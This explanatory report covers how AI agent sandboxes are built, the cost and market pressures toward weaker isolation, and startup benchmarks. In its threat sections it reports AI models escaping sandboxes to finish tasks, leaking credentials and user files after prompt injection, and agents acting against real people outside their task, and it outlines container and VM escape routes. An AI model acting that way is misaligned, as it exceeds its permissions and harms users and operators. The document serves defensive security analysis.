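# How performance and cost pressure push AI agent deployments toward weaker isolation

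## How AI agents are isolated

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running commands or code, and reading the results. An operator can confine that code to a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach. The isolation boundary is the mechanism that separates the sandbox from the host machine and from other users. Stronger boundaries tend to require more start-up time, memory, processor capacity or setup work, which may lead people to accept weaker ones.

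A user of a hosted chat service might upload a spreadsheet of sales figures and ask which regions are falling behind. The model then writes a short Python script that loads the file, groups the rows and draws a chart. Nobody reads the script before it runs. The service has to run it while the user waits, often on machines that are also running other customers' work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one such service, in which Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers inside a sandbox built with the program gVisor, and the sandbox's files last only for the session.

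### Why the code counts as untrusted

Nearly all such scripts are harmless, but the service cannot identify the harmful ones in advance. A script can also go wrong in several ways even when the user intends no harm.

The simplest risk that isolation guards against is a mistake by the model, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but Anthropic also reports that they are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Its models have occasionally left a sandbox to finish a task.

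Another risk comes from the third-party Python packages that the script uses. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker who registers one of the invented names can supply any code they like under it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) cites research in which 20% of the packages that AI models recommended did not exist. The models repeated 43% of the made-up names consistently, so an attacker can guess which names to register.

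Another risk is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in what the agent reads. A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text and can't reliably tell them apart. A cell in a far column of the sales spreadsheet could contain an instruction to send the file to an outside address, and the agent might comply. Hidden instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them out, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

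The cause of an agent's misbehavior hardly matters for sandbox design. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes that it fully controls everything inside the sandbox, whether an attacker or a plain error caused the misbehavior.

Who is at risk depends on where the code runs. On a developer's laptop, it is mainly the user, whose source code and access keys are on the same disk. On a hosted service, the operator and other customers are also at risk. Anthropic says that for its chat product, it needs to protect its own infrastructure and protect customers from each other.

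### The options and their order of strength

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls every program's access to memory, files, devices and the network. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. If the code that handles one of those calls has a flaw, a hostile program may be able to exploit it to take over the whole machine. Sandboxes therefore differ largely in which kernel the untrusted code can call.

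Without a sandbox, an agent's code runs with all the permissions of the user who started it, so it can use that user's files, keys and network connection without exploiting a security flaw. Several coding agents run this way, including Aider and OpenClaw, which had no built-in sandbox in July 2026 according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).

An operating-system policy sandbox runs code on the host machine and its kernel, but the kernel refuses certain requests from that code. Apple's Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a program a restricted view of the file system, and Landlock lets a program give up rights to files and network connections. Any process can use Landlock to restrict itself without an administrator, as Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*. Two kinds of flaw breach such a sandbox. One is a rule that allows too much, which is an easy mistake because a policy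 loose enough for every program exposes most of the kernel. The other is a bug in the kernel, which enforces the rules but is also under attack. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox built from Landlock and a related Linux filter, and states that the sandbox trusts the host's kernel and that kernel vulnerabilities are out of scope.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network. From inside, it looks like a separate computer, but it shares the host's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities in the two years to May 2026, though many of them will be out of reach from inside a container. In the same count, they found four flaws in runc, the program that commonly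 sets up containers, and all four allowed some form of escape.

A user-space kernel is a second kernel placed between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. gVisor, the best-known example, is an ordinary program that intercepts the sandbox's system calls and handles them itself. If a script requests its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table without involving the host's kernel. When a request does need the host, gVisor makes its own system calls from a short permitted list. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 permitted calls, compared with more than 400 available to code in the container product they tested. The gVisor project argues that an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code, to escape. The published record is consistent with that argument so far, with three gVisor flaws reported in the same two years, none of which allowed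 an escape.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, separated from the host by processor hardware. Untrusted code that compromises this kernel is still inside the microVM. The microVM shares with the host the processor, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, and a program called the virtual machine monitor, which supplies the virtual disk and network card. A flaw in either piece of software can breach the boundary. Ordinary virtual machines imitate many devices, whereas microVM programs such as Firecracker imitate very few, so there is less to attack. Even so, Andronchik and Lokhmakov list two Firecracker flaws from 2026 that cross into the host, though nobody had shown that either gives full control of it. They also list one potential escape in Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program.

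An isolate is a separate instance of a language engine, such as V8 for JavaScript, that shares a process with other instances. Code in an isolate cannot make system calls directly and can use only the functions that the surrounding program provides. But only the engine keeps one customer's code out of another's memory, so a bug in the engine can expose another customer's data even if the kernel has no flaw. Isolates are also less suited to some work, such as the spreadsheet script, which uses Python libraries and would not run in a JavaScript engine without special preparation.

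Running an agent with no sandbox provides the weakest isolation, policy sandboxes and containers are stronger, and user-space kernels and microVMs are the strongest. Isolates are hard to rank because they give hostile code very little to call but run multiple customers' code in one process. Policy sandboxes such as Seatbelt are also hard to rank. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but says that it is harder to show the same for Seatbelt and that the answer depends on the threat.

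MicroVMs' advantage over user-space kernels is less certain than the usual ranking suggests, even though gVisor's own documentation calls virtual machines the gold standard. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself, because the code that imitates devices can be more complex than a system call. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 14 kernel features that past attacks had relied on. Code could reach 5 of them from gVisor, 7 from a Firecracker product, 11 from a container product, and 11 and 12 from two other microVM products. These counts do not measure the odds of an escape, since reaching a feature is far from a working attack, but they suggest that using a microVM does not reliably mean a small attack surface.

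Isolation also depends on keeping software up to date. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined Arrakis, an open-source sandbox built on Cloud Hypervisor, it had used the same Cloud Hypervisor version for 471 days. It therefore still had a potential escape vulnerability that Cloud Hypervisor's developers had just fixed. Daytona, the container product in the same comparison, installed a version of runc with all the recent fixes.

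### Strength and sharing

The strength of a sandbox's boundary is separate from how many tasks or users share the sandbox, though arguments about agent security often conflate the two. If a service runs a hundred customers' scripts, one after another, in the same microVM and never resets it, the host is well protected, but the customers have almost no protection from each other because everything their scripts leave behind stays inside the same boundary. A plain container created for each script and deleted afterward would separate the customers better, unless someone had a working kernel exploit.

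A multi-tenant service, which serves several customers on the same machines, can still give each customer a separate sandbox, as gVisor's documentation recommends. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes hosted agents that run this way, with many customers on one host and each agent in its own microVM with its own kernel.

A cold start is the delay while a service creates a sandbox from scratch, before it can run any code. Operators can hide this delay with a warm pool, which is a stock of sandboxes they keep running in advance, or with a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory or disk that they can restore quickly. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises fast restoration even for programs that are using a graphics processor. Neither technique has to weaken isolation, because an unused sandbox from a pool is as clean as a new one, and so is a snapshot taken before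 any user's data arrived. Isolation weakens if the operator returns used sandboxes to the pool or restores a snapshot that contains data from someone's earlier task.

The other pressure is on density, the number of sandboxes that fit on one machine. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to answer, and Wu and colleagues point out that its microVM holds physical memory even then, for the life of the task. An operator who wants to run more tasks on the same machine can use a lighter isolation boundary or put more tasks into each sandbox.

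Pressure of either kind can weaken isolation in four ways.

The operator can choose a weaker boundary, such as a container instead of a microVM. A script that charts a spreadsheet produces the same chart in both, so the operator sees no difference until a hostile script exploits an unpatched flaw in the host's kernel to escape the container.

An operator can reuse a sandbox across tasks, which lets one task compromise a later one without breaching the sandbox's boundary. For example, a spreadsheet uploaded on Monday might contain an injected instruction that makes the agent alter a Python library in the sandbox. If the same user uploads the payroll on Tuesday, the agent's new script loads the altered library.

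An operator can let several users share a sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* warns that a sandbox that persists across users can let one user's session contaminate another's, and recommends a new sandbox for every session.

An agent can also run with no sandbox at all, which leaves an attacker no boundary to defeat. This is the weakest option, but deciding whether to use a sandbox is different from deciding how strong it should be. The choice to go without one is mostly open to individual developers running agents on their own machines, and many of them make it.

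The four can combine, and the name of a technology only partly indicates how well agents are isolated. For example, a provider can truthfully advertise microVMs and still reuse them between tasks.

### What no boundary stops

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that highly capable agents also escaped from ordinary virtual machines in 2026 tests, although the agent in Trail of Bits' test failed to escape from Firecracker.

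Even the strongest isolation boundary does not stop an agent from misusing access its operator gave it, which is a more everyday problem than escape. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) notes that containers and microVMs reduce the damage an agent can do, but an agent with too many permissions still has every credential it was given.

Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside party then reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine allowed the upload, as designed, because it went through an approved address. Anthropic responded by adding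 a filter that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

Agents can act against people even when no attacker is involved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access to test their hacking skills. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI acknowledges that agents took sustained action against real people, outside the scope of the task.

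Prasakis draws two boundaries, one between the sandbox and its host and one between the sandbox and the rest of the network. Replacing a container with a microVM strengthens only the boundary with the host. NVIDIA's red team therefore lists limits on outgoing connections as a separate mandatory control, since an open connection can let an attacker in as well as let data out.

Wang and Zheng consider the risk greatest when access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside are all in one place. Confining a single process cannot separate them, because a legitimate step often needs all three. They propose splitting the task into stages with different permissions. For the spreadsheet, one stage would read the uploaded file without network access, and another would have network access but never see the file's text.

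## Why a team can gain from weaker isolation

A team that picks a container over a microVM may have carefully compared the microVM's extra cost with the cost of a breach and decided that the microVM was not worth the money. The same comparison can lead to a choice that suits the team but is bad for its customers.

### The decision rule

Suppose stronger isolation costs a team an extra c dollars a year in slower starts, bigger machines and setup work. It lowers the yearly probability of a breach by Δp, and a breach would cost the team L dollars. The stronger boundary then saves the team Δp × L a year on average, so a team that cares only about its average costs will buy it if

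c < Δp × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stronger isolation costs $20,000 a year and cuts the probability of a breach by 1.5 percentage points, and that a breach would cost the team $1 million. The benefit to the team is 0.015 × $1,000,000 = $15,000, so it declines the stronger isolation. Now suppose the same breach would also cost the team's customers $3 million. The benefit to everyone is then 0.015 × $4,000,000 = $60,000. The team still declines because L covers only its own loss, and the team and its customers are together $40,000 a year worse off than they could be.

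With these losses, the team buys stronger isolation only if it cuts the probability of a breach by more than 2 percentage points. If customers' losses are counted too, stronger isolation is worth buying when the cut is more than half a point. Between half a point and 2 points, the team turns down isolation that would benefit the team and its customers as a group. Below half a point, the team is right to refuse even if it cares about its customers as much as itself.

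Teams can see the cost c on their monthly bill, but Δp is the number they know least about. Counts of published vulnerabilities, like those of Andronchik and Lokhmakov, suggest which boundaries are weaker, but they don't give the yearly probability that someone breaks into a particular team's machines.

### How much protection is worth buying

The rule above treats protection as a yes-or-no purchase. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend if it can choose any amount. In their model, t is the probability that someone attacks, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, and λ is the firm's loss if it does succeed. The expected loss without further spending is therefore vtλ. Spending z dollars lowers the attacker's probability of success from v to S(z, v), which gives a net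 benefit of

[v − S(z, v)] × tλ − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar helps less than the one before, so the firm reaches this point while some risk remains. They proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

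One case from their paper uses S = v/(αz + 1), with α = 0.00001, tλ = $400,000 and v = 1, so any attack would succeed if the firm spent nothing. The first $100,000 of spending halves the attacker's probability of success, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000. Another $100,000 would lower the probability only from a half to a third, reducing the expected loss by about $67,000. The firm does best to stop at $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss without any spending.

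This ceiling depends heavily on whose losses the firm counts. If the team in the illustrative example has a 2% chance of a breach each year, its own expected loss is $20,000 and the ceiling is about $7,400. Counting the customers' losses too raises the expected loss to $80,000 and the ceiling to about $29,400.

The 37% figure is not a reliable budget for isolation, though. Gordon and Loeb assume that security has no fixed costs, but a team can't adopt only part of a microVM, and it may have to change its machines and monitoring before it gets any benefit. They acknowledge that a firm will spend nothing if the fixed cost is large enough. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) likewise argues that smooth models poorly explain choices between distinct security levels.

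The ceiling also depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases in which enough money removes a threat. The best amount to spend can then reach nearly 50% of the expected loss, or nearly 100% without a technical condition on the smoothness of S. *Investing in Cybersecurity* accepts that the 37% rule can fail, but notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to many other functions.

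Gordon and Loeb also hold the probability of attack fixed, although attackers respond to defenses. When *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added a rational attacker to the model, the defender's best level of spending could rise as high as the full potential loss. Finally, Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and assume the firm is indifferent to risk. An escape that exposed every customer of a small agent platform might bankrupt it, and a platform that fears bankruptcy should spend more than the model recommends.

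A more robust lesson is that the size of a danger doesn't determine how much to spend against it. In the second of Gordon and Loeb's two families, with the same α and tλ, the firm should spend nothing once an attack has more than about a 70% chance of success, because spending would reduce the risk too little. An agent that holds its owner's cloud credentials and has an open network connection may be in a similar position. A prompt injection can steal the credentials without breaching the boundary, so a microVM removes only a small part of the risk.

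### Losses that fall on other people

The loss λ in Gordon and Loeb's model covers only the firm's own losses. These can include future sales lost after a breach, so harm to customers counts if it drives them away. Harm that customers never notice or never trace to the firm doesn't count.

Economists call a cost that one party's choice imposes on others an externality. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) compare insecure computers to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full consequences. They cite the economist Hal Varian's example of antivirus software around 2000. A sensible person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but might not pay $20 to stop one from using their computer to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft, as typical viruses did at the time.

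A company that deploys agents can leave others to bear some of the harm they cause. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) notes that one firm's agents may harm other firms, and cites an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies gain efficiency immediately by deploying unverified agents, while the resulting fragility and security debt fall on society or affect everyone later.

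Shifting losses onto others can make an organization careless as well as unwilling to spend on security. Anderson and Moore describe how American banks had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming lazy because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. An agent platform could similarly pay for microVMs and then neglect to update them, so spending on isolation is a poor measure of how well a platform isolates its agents.

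### Buyers can time a sandbox but cannot see its isolation

Customers could correct much of this by paying more for better isolation, but they would have to recognize it first. Anyone can measure how quickly a sandbox starts, and public leaderboards compare providers on speed. It's much harder to find out whether a provider has patched its host machines or reuses sandboxes between tasks. Customers don't learn much about isolation from using a sandbox, because a weak one that nobody has attacked works just as well as a strong one.

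*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that trade can stop when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would benefit from a sale at a price between those values. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer. As a result, nobody buys at any price.

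Anderson and Moore apply this argument to software. Vendors can claim their products are secure, but buyers have no reason to believe them and so no reason to pay extra for security, which leaves vendors with little reason to invest in it. Often even the vendor doesn't know how secure the product is. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) extends the argument to public directories where AI agents find other agents to hire. In its example, an agent pays for a summary of a contract's indemnification clauses and gets one that is fluent but wrong, written by a smaller and cheaper model than it had reason to expect.

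The sandbox market is unlikely to collapse as Akerlof's used-car market does, because customers mostly pay for somewhere to run code and can check that the code runs. More likely, sandboxes will get faster and cheaper while isolation stays weaker than customers would choose if they could see it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which simulates a lemons market for AI systems in a user study, treats full disclosure as the remedy because it aligns users' decisions with the systems' true quality. Isolation is harder to disclose than accuracy, which a provider can state as a percentage.

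Anderson and Moore observe that companies building a software platform commonly ignore security at first, because they need to attract customers and outside developers quickly, and security makes those developers' work harder. Many agent platforms are at that stage now.

### How two platforms can both end up with weak isolation

Hidden quality and shared losses can combine to trap competitors. Consider two platforms, A and B, again with invented numbers. Each earns $120,000 a year before any of the following:

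- Strong isolation costs a platform $20,000.
- If only one platform isolates weakly, it is faster and takes $30,000 of business from the other.
- Each weakly isolated platform causes breaches that cost both platforms $25,000, because customers lose trust in hosted agents generally.

The table shows what each platform earns, in thousands of dollars.

| | B isolates strongly | B isolates weakly |
|---|---|---|
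| **A isolates strongly** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 45, B earns 125 |
| **A isolates weakly** | A earns 125, B earns 45 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

A earns more by isolating weakly, whether B isolates strongly (125 instead of 100) or weakly (70 instead of 45). B faces the same choice, so both isolate weakly and earn 70, although each would earn 100 if both isolated strongly.

The trap exists because $30,000 of business moves to the faster platform. Without that shift, a platform that weakened its isolation would save $20,000 but lose $25,000, so it would have no reason to weaken it. In general, a platform gains from weak isolation if its savings plus the business it wins exceed its own share of the damage.

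The outcome can be better under other assumptions. Anderson and Moore point out that security sometimes depends on the least careful participant, as when each family guards one stretch of a city wall. Suppose that one weakly isolated platform costs both platforms $60,000 in lost trust, and that a second adds no further damage. If both start with strong isolation, a platform that weakens its isolation alone earns 90 instead of 100, so strong isolation can last. But if both start out weak, a platform that improves alone earns 10 instead of 60. Both situations are stable, and which one the market settles into depends on where it began or on whether the platforms can coordinate.

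### When refusing protection is reasonable

A team with weak isolation is not necessarily making a mistake or harming others. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that computer users who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Herley applied the decision rule above, weighing the effort of following the advice against its benefits, and found that much advice fails the rule even when effort and benefits are totaled across all users.

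One example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into giving up their passwords. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim spent 10 hours sorting out the problem, the average loss across all users was 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much. Stolen money hardly changed the calculation for users, since American banks usually refunded it.

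Herley thinks security experts go wrong by weighing the burden of a precaution against the worst-case harm, when users experience the average case. Arguments for sandboxing agents are open to the same criticism. A stolen cloud account is frightening, but a developer who uses a sandbox has to spend time every week configuring it and fixing the tools it breaks, and may never suffer an attack. In the illustrative example, if the microVM reduced the probability of a breach by only 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $4,000 a year to the team and its customers together, far less than the $20,000 it costs.

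But Herley also says that much of the advice is still beneficial and that experts lack data on how often most attacks succeed. Without that data, neither a team nor an expert can show whether the team's refusal is justified. The argument also depends on the advice requiring effort from users. If a platform's engineers set up microVMs once, thousands of customers are protected without having to think about it, and the remaining drawbacks are expense and slower performance.

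### What rewards strong isolation

Akerlof lists several ways markets deal with hidden quality. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere, and a license certifies a minimum level of skill. A well-known cloud company has a lot to lose from a publicized escape, so it has reason to isolate well even if customers can't inspect its sandboxes. But reputation works only for failures that become known. If an attacker quietly copies a customer's files, the customer may never find out, let alone work out which provider was at fault.

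Competition can even increase investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled several competing firms that build products on one provider's language model. Accidents add to a firm's costs, and a firm with lower costs takes business from its rivals. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, the opposite of what happens to platforms A and B. The results differ mainly because Tsoy's firms bear the costs of their own accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. The model provider may still invest too little because it doesn't capture all the benefit of its safety work. Tsoy's model concerns safety training and leaves out catastrophic risks, but a company that rents out sandboxes to agent developers could be in the same position as the provider.

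Large customers may be able to ask questions that individual developers can't. If customers who check isolation moved $10,000 of business toward the better-isolated platform in the table, instead of $30,000 toward the faster one, both platforms would choose strong isolation. Kanai and Matsuura study a planned Japanese system that would publish security ratings of three to five stars for companies, so that buyers can use them to choose suppliers. In their model, a company with no stars loses more business as more of the market adopts the system, and past a critical mass, companies join to survive.

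They also found a risk, which they call the "checkbox compliance trap," that companies stop at the lowest rating. Large subsidies for the three-star level can make this worse by making four stars less appealing in comparison. Something similar could happen with agents if customers only ask whether a provider uses sandboxes. A provider that reuses containers could answer yes as truthfully as one that creates a new microVM for every task.

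The best reason to expect strong isolation from large platforms is that they bear much of the loss when a sandbox fails. Code that escapes its sandbox on a machine serving many customers can reach the platform's own systems, and the platform may lose many customers at once. Suppose such an escape would cost a platform $5 million. Cutting its annual probability by 1.5 percentage points is worth $75,000 a year, five times as much as to the team in the first example. The setup work costs about the same however many customers share it, but the cost of memory and processor time grows with every sandbox.

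This incentive is weaker for damage that stays within one customer's account. Suppose a spreadsheet corrupts a sandbox on Monday, and payroll data leaks when the same sandbox is reused on Tuesday. The customer suffers most of the harm and may not connect the leak to the spreadsheet. A platform could therefore reasonably keep strong boundaries between customers while reusing sandboxes across one customer's tasks.

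### Predictions

A good test of this theory is whether isolation varies with costs, losses and what buyers can see. Weak isolation alone is poor evidence, because habit or ignorance could also explain it.

If teams avoid stronger isolation because it adds delay, memory use or setup work, isolation should be weakest where that overhead is greatest. Teams would also switch to stronger isolation once it added little overhead or became automatic, even if the threat hadn't changed. If they kept using containers anyway, something other than overhead would be holding them back.

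If externalities explain weak isolation, it should also be weaker where other people bear the loss. Of two teams with the same costs, the one whose breaches mainly hurt customers or outsiders should spend less on isolation. Platforms that run many customers' code on shared machines should have stronger boundaries between customers than between one customer's tasks. Developers who run agents on their own laptops bear much of the loss themselves, so if they also skip sandboxes, Herley's point about effort explains it better than externalities do.

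Finally, isolation is likely to be weaker where buyers compare speed but not security. Providers in such markets will probably advertise their start-up times and give few details about patching or reuse. Providers that sell to large customers with their own security reviewers are likely to isolate more strongly, even if that makes their service somewhat slower.

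## How much isolation slows agents down

Published start-up times for Firecracker range from 69 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds, mostly because researchers timed different things. Some measured the time until the microVM's kernel was running, others the time until a program inside had answered a request. Start-up is also only part of the wait for an agent's user. A task can last minutes, including the time it takes for the sandbox's files to arrive, Python to load its packages and the model to generate its next step. In most of the tests below, a stronger boundary adds between 0.1 and 2 seconds at the start and lengthens the task by less than 10%. Missing files and packages can add 15 seconds or more.

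### Starting a sandbox

The most familiar boot time for a microVM, 125 milliseconds, comes from *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), which describes how Amazon used the program of that name in Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on demand. The boot tests measured the time from the launch of the Firecracker process until the new kernel started its first program, which only signaled that it was running. The microVM had no network connection, which would have added about 20 milliseconds, and its kernel had almost no drivers. The standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer in the same test, partly because it looked for old devices that Firecracker doesn't emulate.

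Even 125 milliseconds was too slow for Lambda, because a customer's request would sometimes be waiting for the new microVM. Amazon therefore kept a small warm pool on each machine. The pool's average size is the rate at which the machine needs new microVMs multiplied by the time each one takes to create. At eight a second, that is 8 × 0.125 = 1 spare microVM. If each took a full second, the machine would need eight. Although Amazon's engineers had designed the microVMs to start quickly, Lambda also reused each one for many successive calls to the same customer function, for up to 12 hours.

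*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), an early study of gVisor, timed containers as they were created and destroyed one after another on a single server. Each cycle took 1.014 seconds with an ordinary container and 1.117 seconds with gVisor in its more common mode, an increase of about 10%. gVisor's *Performance Guide* likewise attributes most of the start-up time in its own tests to Docker, the program that manages the containers.

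Two more recent papers compare several boundaries under more realistic conditions. *Nanvix* (2026) timed a small web server that returns whatever it receives, from sending the first request, before any sandbox existed, to receiving the reply. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed a complete container start, which covers more work than booting a virtual machine. The table gives their results in milliseconds, and the first column shows medians over 1,000 starts.

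| Boundary | Request to first reply | Complete container start |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary process) | 3 | not tested |
| Docker container | not tested | 570 |
| gVisor | 161 | 680 |
| Kata Containers (one small virtual machine per container) | not tested | 1,900 |
| Firecracker, booting Linux | 1,055 | 2,400 |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 | not tested |

Both papers promote their own rival to Firecracker, so there was no reason to tune Firecracker carefully. Their results still rank the startup times in the same order. gVisor takes about a tenth of a second longer to start than a container, as it did in 2019, and a microVM that boots Linux from scratch takes one to two seconds longer than either.

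When restored from a snapshot, however, Firecracker answered in 69 milliseconds, less than half of gVisor's time. gVisor's start times also varied more, with one start in a hundred taking about 1.2 seconds or more. Whether the stronger boundary is slower therefore depends on how the operator starts the microVM. Speed is a real reason to prefer containers if every microVM boots from scratch, but a much weaker one if the operator restores a clean snapshot.

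A restored microVM may not be ready for work immediately. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured a restore time of 424.7 milliseconds on a self-hosted copy of E2B, a sandbox service for agents. Waiting for the agent's first response after the virtual machine had resumed took up 61% of that time. *SpecBox* (2026) describes a similar delay for agents that use outside tools. Snapshots have cut the boot to milliseconds, but the agent still has to connect to each tool, find out what it can do and attach the files it needs, as it would in a container.

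### What the public leaderboards measure

Customers comparing sandbox providers are more likely to see ComputeSDK's leaderboards than tests like these. The leaderboards rank commercial services as a customer would use them.

ComputeSDK's *Burst TTI Benchmark* requests 100 sandboxes at once and measures each one's time to interactive (TTI), the time from the request to the first successful command. It converts each time t, in seconds, to a score of 100 × (1 − t/10), and anything slower than 10 seconds scores zero. It then averages the scores for the median, 95th-percentile and 99th-percentile times, weighted 60%, 25% and 15%, and multiplies the result by the share of requests that succeeded.

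In the latest results, E2B's three times are 1.11, 1.40 and 1.53 seconds. They earn 88.9, 86.0 and 84.7 points, and since every request succeeded, E2B's score is

0.60 × 88.9 + 0.25 × 86.0 + 0.15 × 84.7 = 87.5

ComputeSDK's *DAX Benchmark* tests a developer's workload instead. Inside a new sandbox, it installs system packages, downloads a JavaScript toolkit, copies the source code of the coding agent OpenCode, installs the libraries it needs, and checks the code for type errors. The benchmark reports the median time for the whole sequence and how many of the seven phases each provider completed.

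If the boundary largely determined speed, services with the same boundary would rank close together. ComputeSDK doesn't list boundaries, but other sources identify some. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison treats Daytona as a container product. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes E2B as built on Firecracker, and LogRocket's *Comparing AI agent sandbox platforms* lists CodeSandbox as a Firecracker service. The ranks below are by median time among the 38 providers in each test.

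| Provider | Boundary | Burst test | Developer workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 0.56 s (11th) | 42.6 s (5th) |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | 1.11 s (20th) | 77.4 s (23rd) |
| CodeSandbox | Firecracker microVM | 10.79 s (33rd) | Failed after 5 of 7 phases |

Daytona, the container service, is the fastest of the three, as the theory predicts. But in the burst test E2B took only twice as long as Daytona, while CodeSandbox took almost ten times as long as E2B with the same kind of boundary. Three providers are too few to establish how much isolation slows agents down, but they show that a customer can't infer a provider's boundary from its speed ranking. A burst of 100 requests also tests how much spare capacity a provider keeps and how well its control software handles many requests at once.

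Products also rank differently in the two tests. Miosa had the fastest median in the burst test, at 0.07 seconds, but completed no phase of the developer workload. Microsandbox came 34th in the burst test, at 15.7 seconds, and 12th in the developer workload. Some failures in the developer workload have nothing to do with speed or security, because the test requires administrator rights and a package manager inside the sandbox. Daytona beat E2B by half a second in the burst test and by 35 seconds in the developer workload. The isolation boundary may account for some of that difference, but so may processors, disks and network connections, and the benchmark can't separate their effects.

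None of the scoring rewards isolation. ComputeSDK's *How the Numbers Are Made* explains that its sandbox scores combine speed, reliability and completed work. A provider that replaced its microVMs with containers, or handed out used sandboxes without cleaning them, could rise in the burst ranking with no penalty for the weaker isolation. ComputeSDK publishes its code and raw results and calls its benchmarks independent, but the document doesn't mention whether any provider sponsors ComputeSDK or sells through it.

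Vendors compete on these numbers. Rivet's *Benchmarks* advertises a median cold start of 4.8 milliseconds for its lightweight product agentOS, compared with 440 milliseconds for E2B, and directs readers to ComputeSDK for independent data. E2B's time in the burst test was 1.11 seconds because that test measured the same service under different conditions. The difference between 4.8 and 440 milliseconds is less than half a second, which a user could easily miss if the model then takes several seconds to write its first line of code.

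### Downloading files and loading packages

A sandbox that has started may still lack what the agent's code needs. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes to provide what a typical data-analysis script needs. The measurement began with a container image, the packaged files from which a sandbox starts, containing three Python packages for data, machine learning and language processing. The host machine had no copy of the image and had to fetch it over a fast connection of one gigabit per second.

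The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and extracting the single image layer that held the packages took 15.0 seconds of that, and starting the container and importing the packages took another 2.1 seconds. Even if a weaker boundary made starting and importing instantaneous, the user would still wait more than 15 seconds.

Keeping the image on the host avoids the download, but Python still has to load the packages. Sivaraman and colleagues imported each of the three from a large image already on the machine. Each import took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds from source files and 1.0 to 2.8 seconds from files compiled in advance. When they restored a snapshot taken after the import, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

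Snapshots have a limitation of their own, which is that the service must guess what an agent will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first step. One snapshot with every package would be slow to restore, and a separate snapshot for every combination would fill the disk. Readie therefore prepares a few dozen snapshots and picks the one with the lowest predicted start-up time for each script:

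start-up time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × snapshot size in megabytes + import time of missing packages

The first two numbers come from restoring 50 snapshots of different sizes and fitting a straight line. The 0.32 seconds is the time to create the sandbox, whatever it contains.

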